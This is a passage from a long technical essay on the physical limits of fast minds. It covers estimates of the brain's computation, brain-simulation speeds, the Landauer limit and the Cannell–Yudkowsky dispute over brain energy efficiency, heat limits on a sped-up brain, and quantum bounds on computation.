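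If they are right about modelling, the emulation route fails. But their conclusion that no machine could match the brain also depends on the premise that a machine must model the brain to match it, whereas aeroplanes fly without modelling birds. Chalmers's second argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight or any model of it, so people might also produce it by variation and selection, or by training.

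### How much computation the brain's work takes

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough for a machine to perform tasks as well as a brain does, given the right software. He used four methods in his 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*

- The mechanistic method counts what a model of the brain's signalling would have to compute. Between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations for each arrival gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.
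- The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, such as the retina or the areas that recognise objects, and scales up the cost to the whole brain. Moravec's estimate from the retina was an early example.
- The limit method starts from the brain's power supply of about 20 watts. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, and at body temperature 20 watts would pay for at most 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second.
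- The communication method compares how much information moves around in a brain and in a computer. Carlsmith gave this one the least weight.

He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that the chance of needing more than 10²¹ is under 10%. The high figures come mainly from doubts about what a neuron does. Beniaguev, Segev and London trained a network to imitate a pyramidal cell. If a machine had to replace every neuron with a similar network, each using about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, it would need 10²¹ FLOP/s in total.

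The limit method caps the number of bits the brain erases, but this may not cap the number of operations a computer needs to emulate it. A conventional computer might need many operations to imitate a physical process that erases few bits or none. Carlsmith also warned that neuroscientists don't agree on how much computing power it takes to match the brain, and that his figures cover only running the software, not creating it, which may be very hard.

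His central figure is a thousandth of Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for a model of every spike, and a ten-millionth of their estimate for a model of voltages inside neurons. The two reports don't contradict each other, because matching an ability can take much less computation than copying the biology behind it. A pocket calculator needs very little computation to multiply better than a person, whereas a faithful copy of a person multiplying would have to include even the neurons that control posture. But matching an ability this way requires knowing how to produce it without copying the brain. Emulation doesn't require that knowledge, but it takes more computation.

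The possible speed of an emulated brain varies greatly across this range. Zanichelli and colleagues put the theoretical peak of xAI's original Colossus cluster, with 100,000 H100 chips, at over 10²⁰ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. If a brain's work takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the cluster has enough computing power for a mind 100,000 times faster than a human one. At 10¹⁷ the factor is 1,000, and at 10²¹ the cluster would run ten times slower than a brain. These speeds are upper limits, because real chips are often idle until data arrives.

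### How fast simulations run

Researchers measure the speed of a brain simulation by its real-time factor, the computing time divided by the simulated time. A factor of 2 means one second of brain activity takes two seconds to compute, and a factor below 1 means the simulation runs faster than the tissue it models.

Many groups compare hardware by running a model that Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann published in 2014. It represents the roughly 77,000 neurons under one square millimetre of cortical surface, with about 300 million synapses. It treats each neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs, leaks charge and fires at a threshold. In 2018 the model ran 20 times slower than real time on SpiNNaker, a computer built for neural simulations. By 2023 a group in Aachen had it running 20 times faster than real time on 35 boards of reprogrammable chips.

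Analogue chips go faster still. On BrainScaleS, a system developed in Heidelberg, each neuron is a small circuit whose voltage follows the same equations as a cell membrane's. The circuit has very little capacitance to charge, so its voltage changes much faster than a membrane's. The first version ran 10,000 times faster than biology, and the second runs 1,000 times faster. BrainScaleS shows in hardware that simple spiking neurons can work at the speed that Yudkowsky and Soares propose, though only on a small scale. A whole silicon wafer of the first version held about 200,000 neurons and 44 million synapses, or 220 synapses per neuron, while neurons in the cortex have thousands.

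| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Detail | Hardware | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainScaleS-2 | 512 | 131,000 | Analogue spiking neurons | One chip | 0.001 |
| Patch of cortex (2023) | 77,000 | 300 million | Point neurons | 35 boards | 0.05 |
| Mouse cortex (2025) | 9 million | 26 billion | Branching neurons with many compartments | Fugaku supercomputer | About 30 |
| Human-scale cerebellum | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | Point neurons | 82,944 nodes of the K computer | 578 |
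| Human-scale brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point neurons | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 |

The mouse simulation, by the Allen Institute in Seattle and Japanese colleagues, is the most detailed of the large simulations. The two human-scale figures come from Zanichelli and colleagues, who describe such runs as tests of feasibility. Neither human-scale simulation copies a real person's wiring. For the whole-brain model, Lu and colleagues assigned connections at random within limits taken from brain scans, and the model has between a twentieth and a half of the synapses in a real brain.

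The speed-up disappears partly because the work grows faster than the hardware. Human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, some 200,000 times as many as the patch in the second row. At 35 boards per patch, simulating them would take seven million boards, without connecting the patches to each other. More detailed neuron models multiply the computation further. Zanichelli and colleagues give 4 to 40 operations per millisecond for a point neuron, and a few hundred to well over a thousand for one that models the sodium and potassium channels. A model neuron with many compartments repeats that calculation in each of them.

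Memory is another constraint. The GPUs that Lu and colleagues used had 16 gigabytes each, or under five bytes per synapse, and they needed thousands of chips just to hold the model. The machine also has to look up the synapses that each spike reaches, so the simulation slowed down when the neurons fired more often. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, every two years computing speed has tripled, while the rate at which chips can read memory has grown 1.6-fold and the rate at which they can exchange data 1.4-fold. They consider memory and the connections between chips, rather than arithmetic, to be the main obstacles now to simulating brains the size of a mammal's.

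The time computers spend waiting for messages also limits the simulation's speed. A message between two computers in a cluster takes at least about a microsecond. If all of them must exchange spikes after every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, the simulation can run at most 100 times faster than the brain, however many computers share the work.

This limit is less strict for distant brain regions, because signals between them take 20 milliseconds or more. Computers simulating those regions could therefore exchange spikes only once every 20 milliseconds of simulated time, and a communication delay of one microsecond would allow a 20,000-fold speed-up. Neurons with short connections would have to be simulated on the same chip. Existing simulations of large brains run far below this maximum speed because of other limits.

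Programs can also save work by updating a synapse only when a spike reaches it, since most neurons are silent at any moment. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this cuts the arithmetic for a whole brain by a few orders of magnitude. The saving is smaller when many neurons are active, and detailed neuron models benefit less because their voltages change constantly.

### What is missing for a human brain

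Nobody has scanned a whole human brain finely enough to show its synapses. The largest piece imaged at that resolution is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. The data took 1.4 petabytes to store, and the first release included only 104 neurons that people had checked by hand, out of about 16,000 cells. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a scan of an entire brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes before compression, more than a tenth of all the digital storage in the world in 2025.

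Correcting the traced neurons has cost more than imaging them. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million, and that paying people to correct the traced neurons would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. A 2025 preprint reports software that makes this correction 84 times more productive. If that gain held for a whole mouse brain, correction would cost between $83 million and $250 million. Scanning a brain is thus an expensive engineering problem, but researchers are making quick progress on it.

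The properties of the synapses are harder to determine. Electron microscopes show a synapse's shape but very little of its chemistry, such as which receptors it has. In mouse cortex, though, a synapse's size predicts its strength. Philip Shiu and colleagues relied largely on wiring when they modelled the brain of a fruit fly in 2024, with over 127,000 point neurons and 50 million synapses. They set each connection's strength from the number of synapses and its sign from the predicted neurotransmitter, and adjusted one parameter for the whole brain. Of the 164 predictions about feeding and grooming that they could compare with experiments, 91% were correct.

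The roundworm *C. elegans* gives reason to doubt that this result generalises. It has only about 300 neurons, and biologists published its wiring in 1986, yet nobody has emulated it faithfully. When researchers stimulated its neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs, the signals often took different routes from those the wiring suggested. Some neurons influenced each other through chemicals released outside the synapses. The fly model leaves out most such effects, and the circuits it covers produce fairly direct responses to stimuli.

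Researchers would also need a way to tell whether an emulation worked. No one has recorded every spike from even 90% of an animal's neurons at once, and a single probe in a human brain records about a hundred neurons. A model can produce similar activity with quite different settings, so a good match may be a coincidence. Lu and colleagues matched brain scans with a correlation of 0.98 in the regions that received the input, but that kind of scan averages the activity of about a million neurons at each point. A stricter test would be to stimulate or silence particular neurons and check whether the brain and the model react the same way.

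Most large models also lack the slow changes in synapses that store memories. An emulation without these changes couldn't remember its own conclusions from one hour to the next, so it would gain little from having a thousand times as many hours.

Opinions differ on how much of this is a matter of time. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human emulation as a question of when and suggests a few decades. The article is about the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, one of whom works at the institute. A 2026 review led by Ruohan Zhang emphasises measurement. According to the University of Warwick's summary, *How close are we to building a digital copy*, a model's fidelity depends on how much of a living brain researchers can observe, check and keep up to date, and adding simulated neurons doesn't help with that. Zanichelli and colleagues agree that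 no technology now in prospect could record every neuron in a human brain. They hope instead to learn the rules by which structure determines function in worms, fish and flies, and to apply them to a scan of a larger brain.

### Whether emulation has to be practical

The claim that physics permits a fast mind doesn't depend on whether anyone can scan a brain. Even if every attempt to read a brain's synapses failed, a program that did what a brain does could still exist, and a fast computer could still run it.

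The possibility argument does need scale separation. Sandberg and Bostrom remark that an atom-for-atom copy of a brain would be a kind of emulator. Such a copy would run at exactly the same speed as the original. A faster version has to leave something out or do it in another way, so it requires a level of description detailed enough to preserve thinking and coarse enough for hardware to run it faster than the brain does. Analogue chips show that simple spiking neurons can run 10,000 times faster than real ones, but no experiment has yet shown that such neurons are detailed enough to preserve thinking.

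If they aren't, a machine might still match the brain's abilities without copying its parts, and Carlsmith's estimates would apply instead of Sandberg and Bostrom's. Its builders would then have to find the right software by design or training, which emulation was supposed to make unnecessary.

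## The energy cost of running a brain faster

How hot a sped-up brain would get depends on how far engineers can cut the energy each operation uses. Yudkowsky thinks the laws of physics allow about a million-fold reduction. Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that a conventional computer the size of a brain could achieve only about a tenfold reduction.

### The Landauer limit

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that erasing a bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat.

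1. A bit of memory can be in two states, 0 or 1. Erasing it leaves it in one fixed state, say 0, whatever it held before.
2. The laws of physics never take two different starting points to exactly the same end point. The difference between a former 0 and a former 1 must therefore pass into the surroundings, whose atoms end up with twice as many possible arrangements.
3. Entropy is Boltzmann's constant, *k*, times the natural logarithm of the number of possible arrangements. Doubling that number adds *k* ln 2.
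4. Temperature is the exchange rate between energy and entropy, as the physicist Jess Riedel puts it in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020). Adding *k* ln 2 of entropy to surroundings at absolute temperature *T* therefore takes *kT* ln 2 of heat.

Body temperature is 310 kelvin and *k* is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, so the limit for a brain is 2.97 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. This is about 0.0185 electronvolts. One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains when accelerated through 1 volt, or 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules.

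A single gas molecule in a box gives the same result. A partition divides the box in half, and the molecule represents 0 when it is in the left half and 1 when it is in the right. Erasing the bit means removing the partition and slowly pushing a piston in from the right until the molecule is in the left half. One molecule in a volume *V* exerts a pressure of *kT*/*V*, so halving the volume takes *kT* ln 2 of work. The molecule is no hotter afterwards, so all the work has left the box as heat.

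The limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that never erased anything could avoid it. This is the idea behind reversible computing (see "The limits that physics sets on computation").

### Why fast, reliable switches need more

A fast piston hits the molecule harder and does more work than *kT* ln 2, so only an infinitely slow erasure reaches the limit. In 2012 Antoine Bérut and colleagues tested this with a microscopic bead that a laser held in one of two positions. The heat released fell towards the limit as they lengthened each erasure to tens of seconds.

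Reliability also takes energy. An energy barrier separates a switch's two states, and random thermal motion carries the switch across it with a probability of roughly e^(−*E*/*kT*), where *E* is the barrier's height. With a barrier of only *kT* ln 2, the probability is one half, and the switch is useless. Suppose a chip performs 10¹⁹ switching operations a second and is allowed one error a year. That is one error in about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, so the barrier must be about 61 *kT* high, or 88 times the Landauer limit.

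The machine needs the barrier, but in principle it doesn't have to lose the barrier's energy at each switch. Ordinary chips lose it because they charge a wire from the power supply and then drain the charge to ground. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* describes tens of *kT* per bit as ambitious but physically realistic for the successors to today's transistors. By Cannell's estimate, a graphics processor from 2021 used about 100 electronvolts per switch, over 5,000 times the Landauer limit.

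### The energy of a synaptic event

The brain uses about 20 watts. Suppose that signalling uses 10 of those watts, and that between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses every second. Each arrival then uses 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻¹³ joules. If each arrival counts as one bit, this is 3 million to 30 million times the Landauer limit.

Other measurements support the lower end of this range. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) estimates that a synapse in primate cortex uses 160,000 to 280,000 molecules of ATP a second. At about 8 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per molecule, a synapse that receives one spike a second uses 1.3 to 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per spike. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter gives a figure between these two values, 15,000 attojoules (1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules).

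Researchers can also measure how much information a cell transmits, instead of assuming one bit per event. *Brain activity and cognition* cites a study of blowfly vision that found an energy use of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per bit, 17 million times the limit. The paper equates this with 10,000 ATP molecules, but that many molecules hold less than a fiftieth of that energy. The original study, which Simon Laughlin and colleagues published in 1998, gave 10,000 molecules for sending a bit across one synapse and 1 to 10 million for sending it through a whole cell. Even the lower figure is a few hundred thousand times the limit.

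Yudkowsky's claim that the brain is about six orders of magnitude from the limit is based on comparisons like these. In late 2021 he called the brain's computation "half a million times less efficient" than thermodynamics allows (quoted in Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*). He said this was because neurons must pump thousands of ions in and out of every stretch of axon and dendrite before they can fire again.

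### Cannell's case for an efficient brain

Cannell objects that a synapse does far more than flip a bit. When a spike arrives, the synapse lets charged particles through a membrane, which in effect multiplies the signal by the synapse's strength. The number of particles that get through varies at random, so a precise result needs many of them.

With *N* particles, the random variation is about √*N*, so the synapse can distinguish roughly √*N* levels. A precision of 8 bits means 256 levels, which takes 256², or about 65,000 particles. Cannell rounds this to 100,000. He allows 0.1 electronvolts for each, since a single particle can be somewhat unreliable, and gets 10,000 electronvolts per multiplication. That is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, or about 540,000 times the Landauer limit, which is enough to account for all of Yudkowsky's factor of half a million. Cannell estimates that the whole brain needs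 a minimum of 0.1 to 1 watt for these multiplications.

Cannell then adds the wiring. He treats a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which must use 0.1 to 1 electronvolt to pass a bit to the next. At 10 bits a second, the brain's wiring needs about 1 watt if each nanometre takes 1 electronvolt, and about 0.1 watts if it takes 0.1. The two minimums total 0.2 to 2 watts, while the brain uses 10. He concludes that the brain is within about an order of magnitude of the best a conventional computer of its size could do. A smaller brain with shorter wires could do better.

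The result depends heavily on the 8-bit figure, because each bit of precision removed cuts the number of particles needed to a quarter. Cannell cites measurements of about 5 bits for synapses in the hippocampus. At 5 bits, a multiplication needs about 1,000 particles (32²) and 100 electronvolts. The brain would then use 600 to 6,000 times the minimum energy for each event, not counting the wiring. Cannell answers that synapses vary in precision, and that the most precise ones account for most of the average energy use because the energy needed rises so steeply with precision.

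*Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* also argues that if the brain were a million times less energy-efficient than physics allows, chips should have easily overtaken it. Yet transistors are approaching the smallest size that manufacturers can make, and computers still use more energy than brains for comparable work.

### Thermodynamic and engineering limits

The pseudonymous critic DaemonicSigil replied in April 2023 that most of Cannell's minimums have nothing to do with thermodynamics. No law requires a machine to multiply by counting charged particles. A digital circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers and discards both has to erase at most 16 bits, which takes about 0.3 electronvolts instead of 10,000. To reach that figure, the circuit would need reversible logic so that it erased none of its intermediate results. DaemonicSigil also pointed out that a machine can recover most of the energy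 in a switch's barrier, no matter how reliable the switch must be.

Moving information also has no minimum energy requirement. A hard drive drifting through empty space carries its data any distance without using energy, and whoever catches it can recover the energy that set it moving. Cannell had set aside optical and superconducting links as impractical inside a chip. DaemonicSigil replied that this may be true, but that it is a judgement about what engineers will be able to build, and is less certain than the second law of thermodynamics.

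Cannell replied that he had only ever meant conventional, irreversible computers, which erase information as they run, and he agreed that he should say so each time. With that qualification, his claim no longer contradicts Yudkowsky's 2008 arithmetic, which concerned only the physical minimum. They still disagree about whether anyone could build an irreversible machine that comes much closer to that minimum than the brain does.

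Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, argued in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* that chips waste energy because they use the same voltage to operate transistors and to send signals along wires. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to keep its leakage low, while a wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts for its signal to stand out clearly from electrical noise. Since energy grows with the square of the voltage, a wire run at about 700 times the voltage it needs uses about 500,000 times the energy.

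On Byrnes's account, wires could in principle become almost six orders of magnitude more energy-efficient. Engineers would need either a tiny voltage converter at every transistor or a switch that works at about a millivolt. The switch could be a microscopic lever that carries hundreds of electron charges, so that even a small voltage can move it. Laboratories have demonstrated some of the pieces, but Byrnes doesn't expect them in commercial chips soon. His explanation also answers Cannell's argument from history, because chips may have stalled at a limit of the ordinary transistor rather than of physics.

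The standard formula for charging a wire predicts the losses in real wires, about 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules). A millimetre of on-chip wire has a capacitance of 0.2 picofarads, so charging it at 1 volt takes 200 femtojoules. The wire needs recharging only when a bit differs from the one before, or about half the time, so the average is 100 femtojoules per bit. Cannell's best evidence for his tiles was that they predict the same losses, but this doesn't favour them over the standard formula.

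Byrnes also rejected the idea that a bit is copied from tile to tile along the wire. A signal crosses a wire a tenth of a millimetre long in about a picosecond, whereas a transistor might take 100 picoseconds to raise the voltage. The voltage therefore rises along the whole wire together, and no part of the wire holds an old bit that another part must overwrite.

The dispute led Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had found Cannell's essay convincing, to offer a prize in 2023 for checking its technical claims. The contest drew more than a hundred detailed comments. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* names four winners: Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, Ege Erdil and a nanoelectronics physicist who writes as spxtr. Each received $150, partly from Cannell.

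Erdil had proposed testing the tile model on an ordinary cable, and spxtr did the calculation. If one watt enters a certain 100-metre coaxial cable at 5 gigahertz, about 0.9 watts are lost along the way. The remaining signal is strong enough, in theory, to carry 160 billion bits a second. The loss is therefore about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, well under a hundredth of Cannell's lowest figure of 10. The cable is too thick to fit on a chip, but it is still a counterexample to a claim about all wires.

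Gietelink Oldenziel concluded that the tile model "seems likely invalid", though he found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible. He called himself a layman and gave the prizes for new technical arguments, so the awards don't settle who was right. The calculations are more persuasive, and on wires they favour the critics. But Cannell's practical point still holds, because every commercial chip uses roughly as much energy as he describes.

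### What counts as an operation

In the 2023 discussion, Yudkowsky asked how the brain could be anywhere near the limit. By his count, a synapse releases about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules to pass on one spike, thousands of ions then flow through the membrane, and the cell has to pump everything back. Every step is irreversible. Cannell answered that the synapse uses all these molecules to read its stored strength, multiply, and update the strength so that it can learn. Another commenter objected that this answer confuses the energy needed to reproduce everything a synapse does with the energy needed for whatever part of it contributes to thinking, which may be far less.

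Published estimates differ on how the cortex divides its energy between computation and communication. *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* (Levy and Calvert, 2021) counts combining inputs within a neuron as computation and sending the results elsewhere as communication. The preprint *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* puts computation at only 0.1 watts and long-distance communication at 3.5 watts. An earlier version of the analysis, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (2020), gave computation twice as much power, and communication over 20 times as much as computation, so the split is sensitive to the method.

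The audit supports Cannell's view that wiring accounts for most of the energy use, but it also puts a neuron's computation a factor of 10⁸ from the physical ideal, a larger gap than Yudkowsky's figure. Levy and Calvert get such a large gap partly because they count so few bits. In their 2020 version, they estimate about 7 bits a second per neuron, or about 10¹¹ bits a second for the 16 billion neurons of the cortex. That is at most a thousandth of the number of synaptic events per second in the whole brain. They still consider the design efficient if the energy used for communication is taken as given.

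Physicists whom Open Philanthropy interviewed for Carlsmith's report doubted that the brain comes near the limit. Riedel noted that most of what happens in a brain, such as cell maintenance, produces entropy without computing anything. Nerves that carry a simple signal, like the one to kick a leg, use far more energy than the few bits in the message require. David Wolpert, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), made a similar point about the elaborate machinery that moves a single bit along an axon. He added that some other cell processes, such as building proteins, are very efficient. This contrast suggests that brains may be inefficient even though cells copy DNA efficiently, which Cannell had cited as a reason to expect efficient brains.

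Synapses do seem to be energy-efficient in a narrower sense. *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses* describes earlier experiments on the synapse that relays signals from the eye to the thalamus, a hub deep in the brain. A stronger response to each spike would carry more information and a weaker one would use less energy, but the natural strength gives the most information per unit of energy. This shows that evolution tuned the synapse well for a given kind of machinery, but leaves open whether other machinery could do the same job with much less energy.

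At the other extreme, a few papers put the brain right at the limit. Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, report that it uses only 1.26 times the minimum, an efficiency of 79%. They take 3 watts as the power the brain spends on computing and communication, a figure they attribute to Lennie's energy budget. They then calculate the minimum as

2.97 × 10⁻²¹ joules × 6.24 × 10¹⁸ operations a second × 128 bits = 2.37 watts

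and divide 3 by 2.37. The 128 bits are the two 64-bit numbers that go into each operation. But nobody has observed the brain performing 6.24 × 10¹⁸ operations a second on 64-bit numbers. That rate is the highest estimate from Ma and Guo's own model, in which neurons form small spheres that store information as repeating patterns of voltage.

The rate depends on the model's estimate of how much information a brain can store, and Ma and Guo also give a conservative estimate about 900 times smaller. With the smaller estimate, the minimum falls to about 2.6 milliwatts, and the brain uses over 1,000 times that. With Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second, the brain uses about 8,000 times the minimum. Ma and Guo treat the close match between 3 and 2.37 watts as support for their model, but it could equally be a coincidence. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics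 of the brain*, a journal article with the same figures, calls the estimate of the minimum "merely a rough reference".

*Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) reaches the limit by a different method, counting every movement of a proton in the voltage sensors of ion channels as one logical operation, for a total of 1.2 × 10²¹ operations a second in the cortex. Similarly, Street (2020), in *Upper Limit on the Thermodynamic Information Content of an Action Potential*, uses Landauer's principle to calculate that one spike could process up to 3.4 × 10¹¹ bits. A spike may well involve that many microscopic changes, but the next neuron responds almost only to the spike's arrival time.

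The table compares these ways of counting.

| What counts as one bit | Bits a second | Watts | Times the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information in a neuron's output | 10¹¹ | 0.1 to 0.2 | 10⁸ |
| One spike arriving at a synapse | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10 | 3 to 30 million |
| One charged particle in an 8-bit synapse | 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ | 10 | 30 to 300 |
| One bit of the 64-bit numbers in Ma and Guo's model | 8 × 10²⁰ | 3 | 1.26 |
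| One proton movement in an ion channel | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 3.6 | 1 |

Power varies about a hundredfold across the rows, while the number of bits varies ten-billion-fold, so nearly all the disagreement about the brain's efficiency is about what to count. The physics is much less disputed, since both sides accept the Landauer limit, and the replies on wires and on recovering energy follow from textbook formulas. A calculation can't settle how much of a synapse's activity a mind needs, because that depends on which details an emulation could leave out and still think.

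The first two rows are more relevant to the argument about fast minds, because a faster machine has to reproduce the signals neurons send each other but doesn't need to copy each proton. By that measure, physics leaves room for several orders of magnitude of improvement, though no known technology can achieve most of it.

### The heat of a faster brain

Cannell's estimate assumes that a machine can't use less energy per operation than the brain, so power rises in proportion to speed. He takes the brain's speed as 1 kilohertz, the top firing rate of neurons, and its power as 10 watts. An equivalent machine would use 10 kilowatts at a megahertz and 10 megawatts at a gigahertz.

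The table adds the 10,000-fold speed-up that Yudkowsky and Soares propose. It spreads the heat over about 580 square centimetres, the surface area of a sphere with the brain's volume of 1.3 litres.

| Speed-up | Rate | Power | Heat per square centimetre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 kHz | 10 watts | 0.02 watts |
| 1,000 | 1 MHz | 10 kilowatts | 17 watts |
| 10,000 | 10 MHz | 100 kilowatts | 170 watts |
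| 1 million | 1 GHz | 10 megawatts | 17,000 watts |

An H100 chip gives off about 86 watts per square centimetre, and the surface of the sun about 6,300. Cannell's power densities are about six times higher than those in the table because he assumes the brain has a surface of only 100 square centimetres. Both sets of figures support his conclusion that a brain-sized machine running at a gigahertz would be hotter than the surface of the sun without active cooling.

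As his critics pointed out, real machines have active cooling. The brain does too, shedding its heat into the blood. Water that warms by 30 °C carries away about 126 kilojoules per litre, so cooling the 100-kilowatt machine would take 0.8 litres a second, which is demanding but conceivable for an object of 1.3 litres. The 10-megawatt machine would need 80 litres a second, and no arrangement of channels could carry that much water through it.

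The machine could also be larger. If it were ten times as wide as a brain, its wires would be ten times as long, so even if all its energy went into the wires, its power would rise only tenfold while its surface area rose a hundredfold. A machine 10,000 times faster than a brain would then give off 17 watts per square centimetre, far less than an H100. One a million times faster would still give off 1,700 watts per square centimetre, and the time signals take to cross it would prevent it from being much larger.

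So even if Cannell is right about the energy of each operation, heat limits still allow a 10,000-fold speed-up. He accepts that digital minds could think much faster than people. His claim that a superintelligence couldn't think much faster than an artificial brain applies to two machines with the same hardware and clock rate. A million-fold speed-up, however, depends on whether the energy of each operation can be reduced, which is disputed.

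In the 2025 argument over the 10,000-fold claim, one defender pointed out that chips already run at roughly 10,000 times the brain's power density. Engineers have learned to remove that much heat, whereas brains evolved with only blood to cool them and a limited supply of food. The figure is reasonable for bare silicon but much too high for a complete machine. Compared with a 20-watt brain, an H100 gives off about 2,500 times as much heat per square centimetre of surface and about 30,000 times as much per gram of silicon. A server with eight H100s uses about 10 kilowatts and fills about 150 litres, mostly with cooling and connections, so it has only about four times the brain's power per litre.

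Higher power density also gives a proportional gain in speed only if the chip uses as little energy per operation as the brain does. If the chip uses a thousand times as much, 10,000 times the power density makes it only ten times faster than a brain of the same size.

Existing processors need far more energy than a brain, mainly because they keep a network's weights in separate memory. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* reports that fetching two numbers from memory can take about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them. Cannell estimates that reading 10¹⁵ bits of synaptic strengths across the 3 centimetres between a processor and its memory takes 3 kilojoules. Matching a human brain's speed would mean doing this every 10 milliseconds, which would take 300 kilowatts. *Information Thermodynamics* reports that the Blue Brain Project's supercomputer, which simulated small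 pieces of rodent brain, used about 400 kilowatts. A brain avoids this energy use by storing each strength in the synapse that uses it, and chips that hold their weights beside their arithmetic circuits avoid much of it too.

Several critics thought the question mattered little, because a machine can use more power than a brain does. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the debate took place, commented that a superintelligence could be the size of a factory. A 1-gigawatt power station could supply 10,000 minds at 100 kilowatts each, and on Cannell's figures each would think 10,000 times faster than a person.

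Byrnes calculated that an AI that matched a person's abilities but used 1,000 times the brain's power would need 20 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost $2 an hour, well below the minimum wage where he lived. He expected the world to run out of chips long before it ran out of power for them. Cannell largely agreed, but noted that the world produces less than 5 terawatts of electricity, which would support at most 250 million such AIs.

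Speeding up a mind doesn't change the electricity cost of a given amount of thinking, as long as the energy per operation stays the same. A mind that uses 20 kilowatts at human speed would use 200 megawatts if it ran 10,000 times faster. The electricity would cost $20,000 an hour, but in that hour the mind would do 10,000 hours of human-speed thinking, at $2 each. Processors that fetch every weight from separate memory would use 300 kilowatts at human speed, which would raise the cost to $30 per hour of thinking. That is too expensive for minimum-wage work, but less than many employers pay an engineer.

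## The limits that physics sets on computation

Quantum mechanics, relativity and thermodynamics limit every machine, whatever its parts. These limits are so far above the performance of brains and chips that machines built from known parts will reach the limits set by cooling and power much sooner.

### Energy and the number of steps

A physical system with more energy can change faster. Margolus and Levitin proved by how much in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998):

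*t* ≥ *h* ÷ 4*E*

Here *t* is the time the system needs to reach a state that can always be distinguished from its starting state by measurement, *h* is Planck's constant (6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds), and *E* is the system's average energy above its lowest possible energy.

The formula follows from the fact that each part of a quantum state oscillates at a frequency proportional to its energy. An equal mixture of a part with no energy and a part with energy 2*E* has an average energy of *E*. The first part does not oscillate, while the second completes a cycle every *h*/2*E* seconds. After half a cycle the two parts have opposite signs, and the new state is fully distinct from the old one. Margolus and Levitin proved that no mixture with the same average energy becomes fully distinct from its starting state sooner.

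This system returns to its starting state after another half cycle. A computer has to pass through a long series of different states, and each step takes at least *h*/2*E*. One joule therefore allows about 3 × 10³³ steps a second.

The machine has to contain this energy but doesn't have to release it as heat. Switching in a picosecond, as a transistor does, requires 1.7 × 10⁻²² joules. Cannell's estimate of 100 electronvolts per switch is about 100,000 times that, so the bound doesn't constrain existing chips.

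Using energy alone to set a speed limit for computers assumes that each step of a computation takes the whole machine to a fully distinct state. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes systems whose clock speed can grow without limit relative to their energy as the computation gets longer. Jordan concluded that an upper limit on speed also requires limits on how densely a machine can pack information and how fast it can send it.

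*Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) shows that only a narrow class of quantum states reaches the bound, and that a system with some chance of being in every possible state never can. According to *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025), quantum computers reach it if one counts only the energy of the interactions that operate their gates. Living things process information far more slowly than the bound allows, although some steps of photosynthesis can reach it.

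### Bremermann's limit

In 1962 Hans-Joachim Bremermann proposed a limit on the speed of computation based on mass. He divided the energy in a mass *m*, which is *mc*², by Planck's constant and got a maximum of 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second for each kilogram.

Cryptographers use Bremermann's limit to choose key lengths. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at this limit and testing one key per operation, would try every 256-bit key in about two minutes but would need nearly 10⁷² years to try every 512-bit key.

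Bremermann's limit assumes that all of the machine's mass is available as energy for computing. *Quantum speed limits* (2017), a review, describes his use of the uncertainty principle to derive the limit as largely disputed. The Margolus-Levitin bound has a proper proof and gives a similar number, so the estimate hardly depends on whether Bremermann's reasoning was sound.

### Information in a region of space

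Jacob Bekenstein's bound, from 1981, limits how much information fits inside a sphere of radius *R* that contains energy *E*:

bits ≤ 2π*RE* ÷ (*ħc* ln 2)

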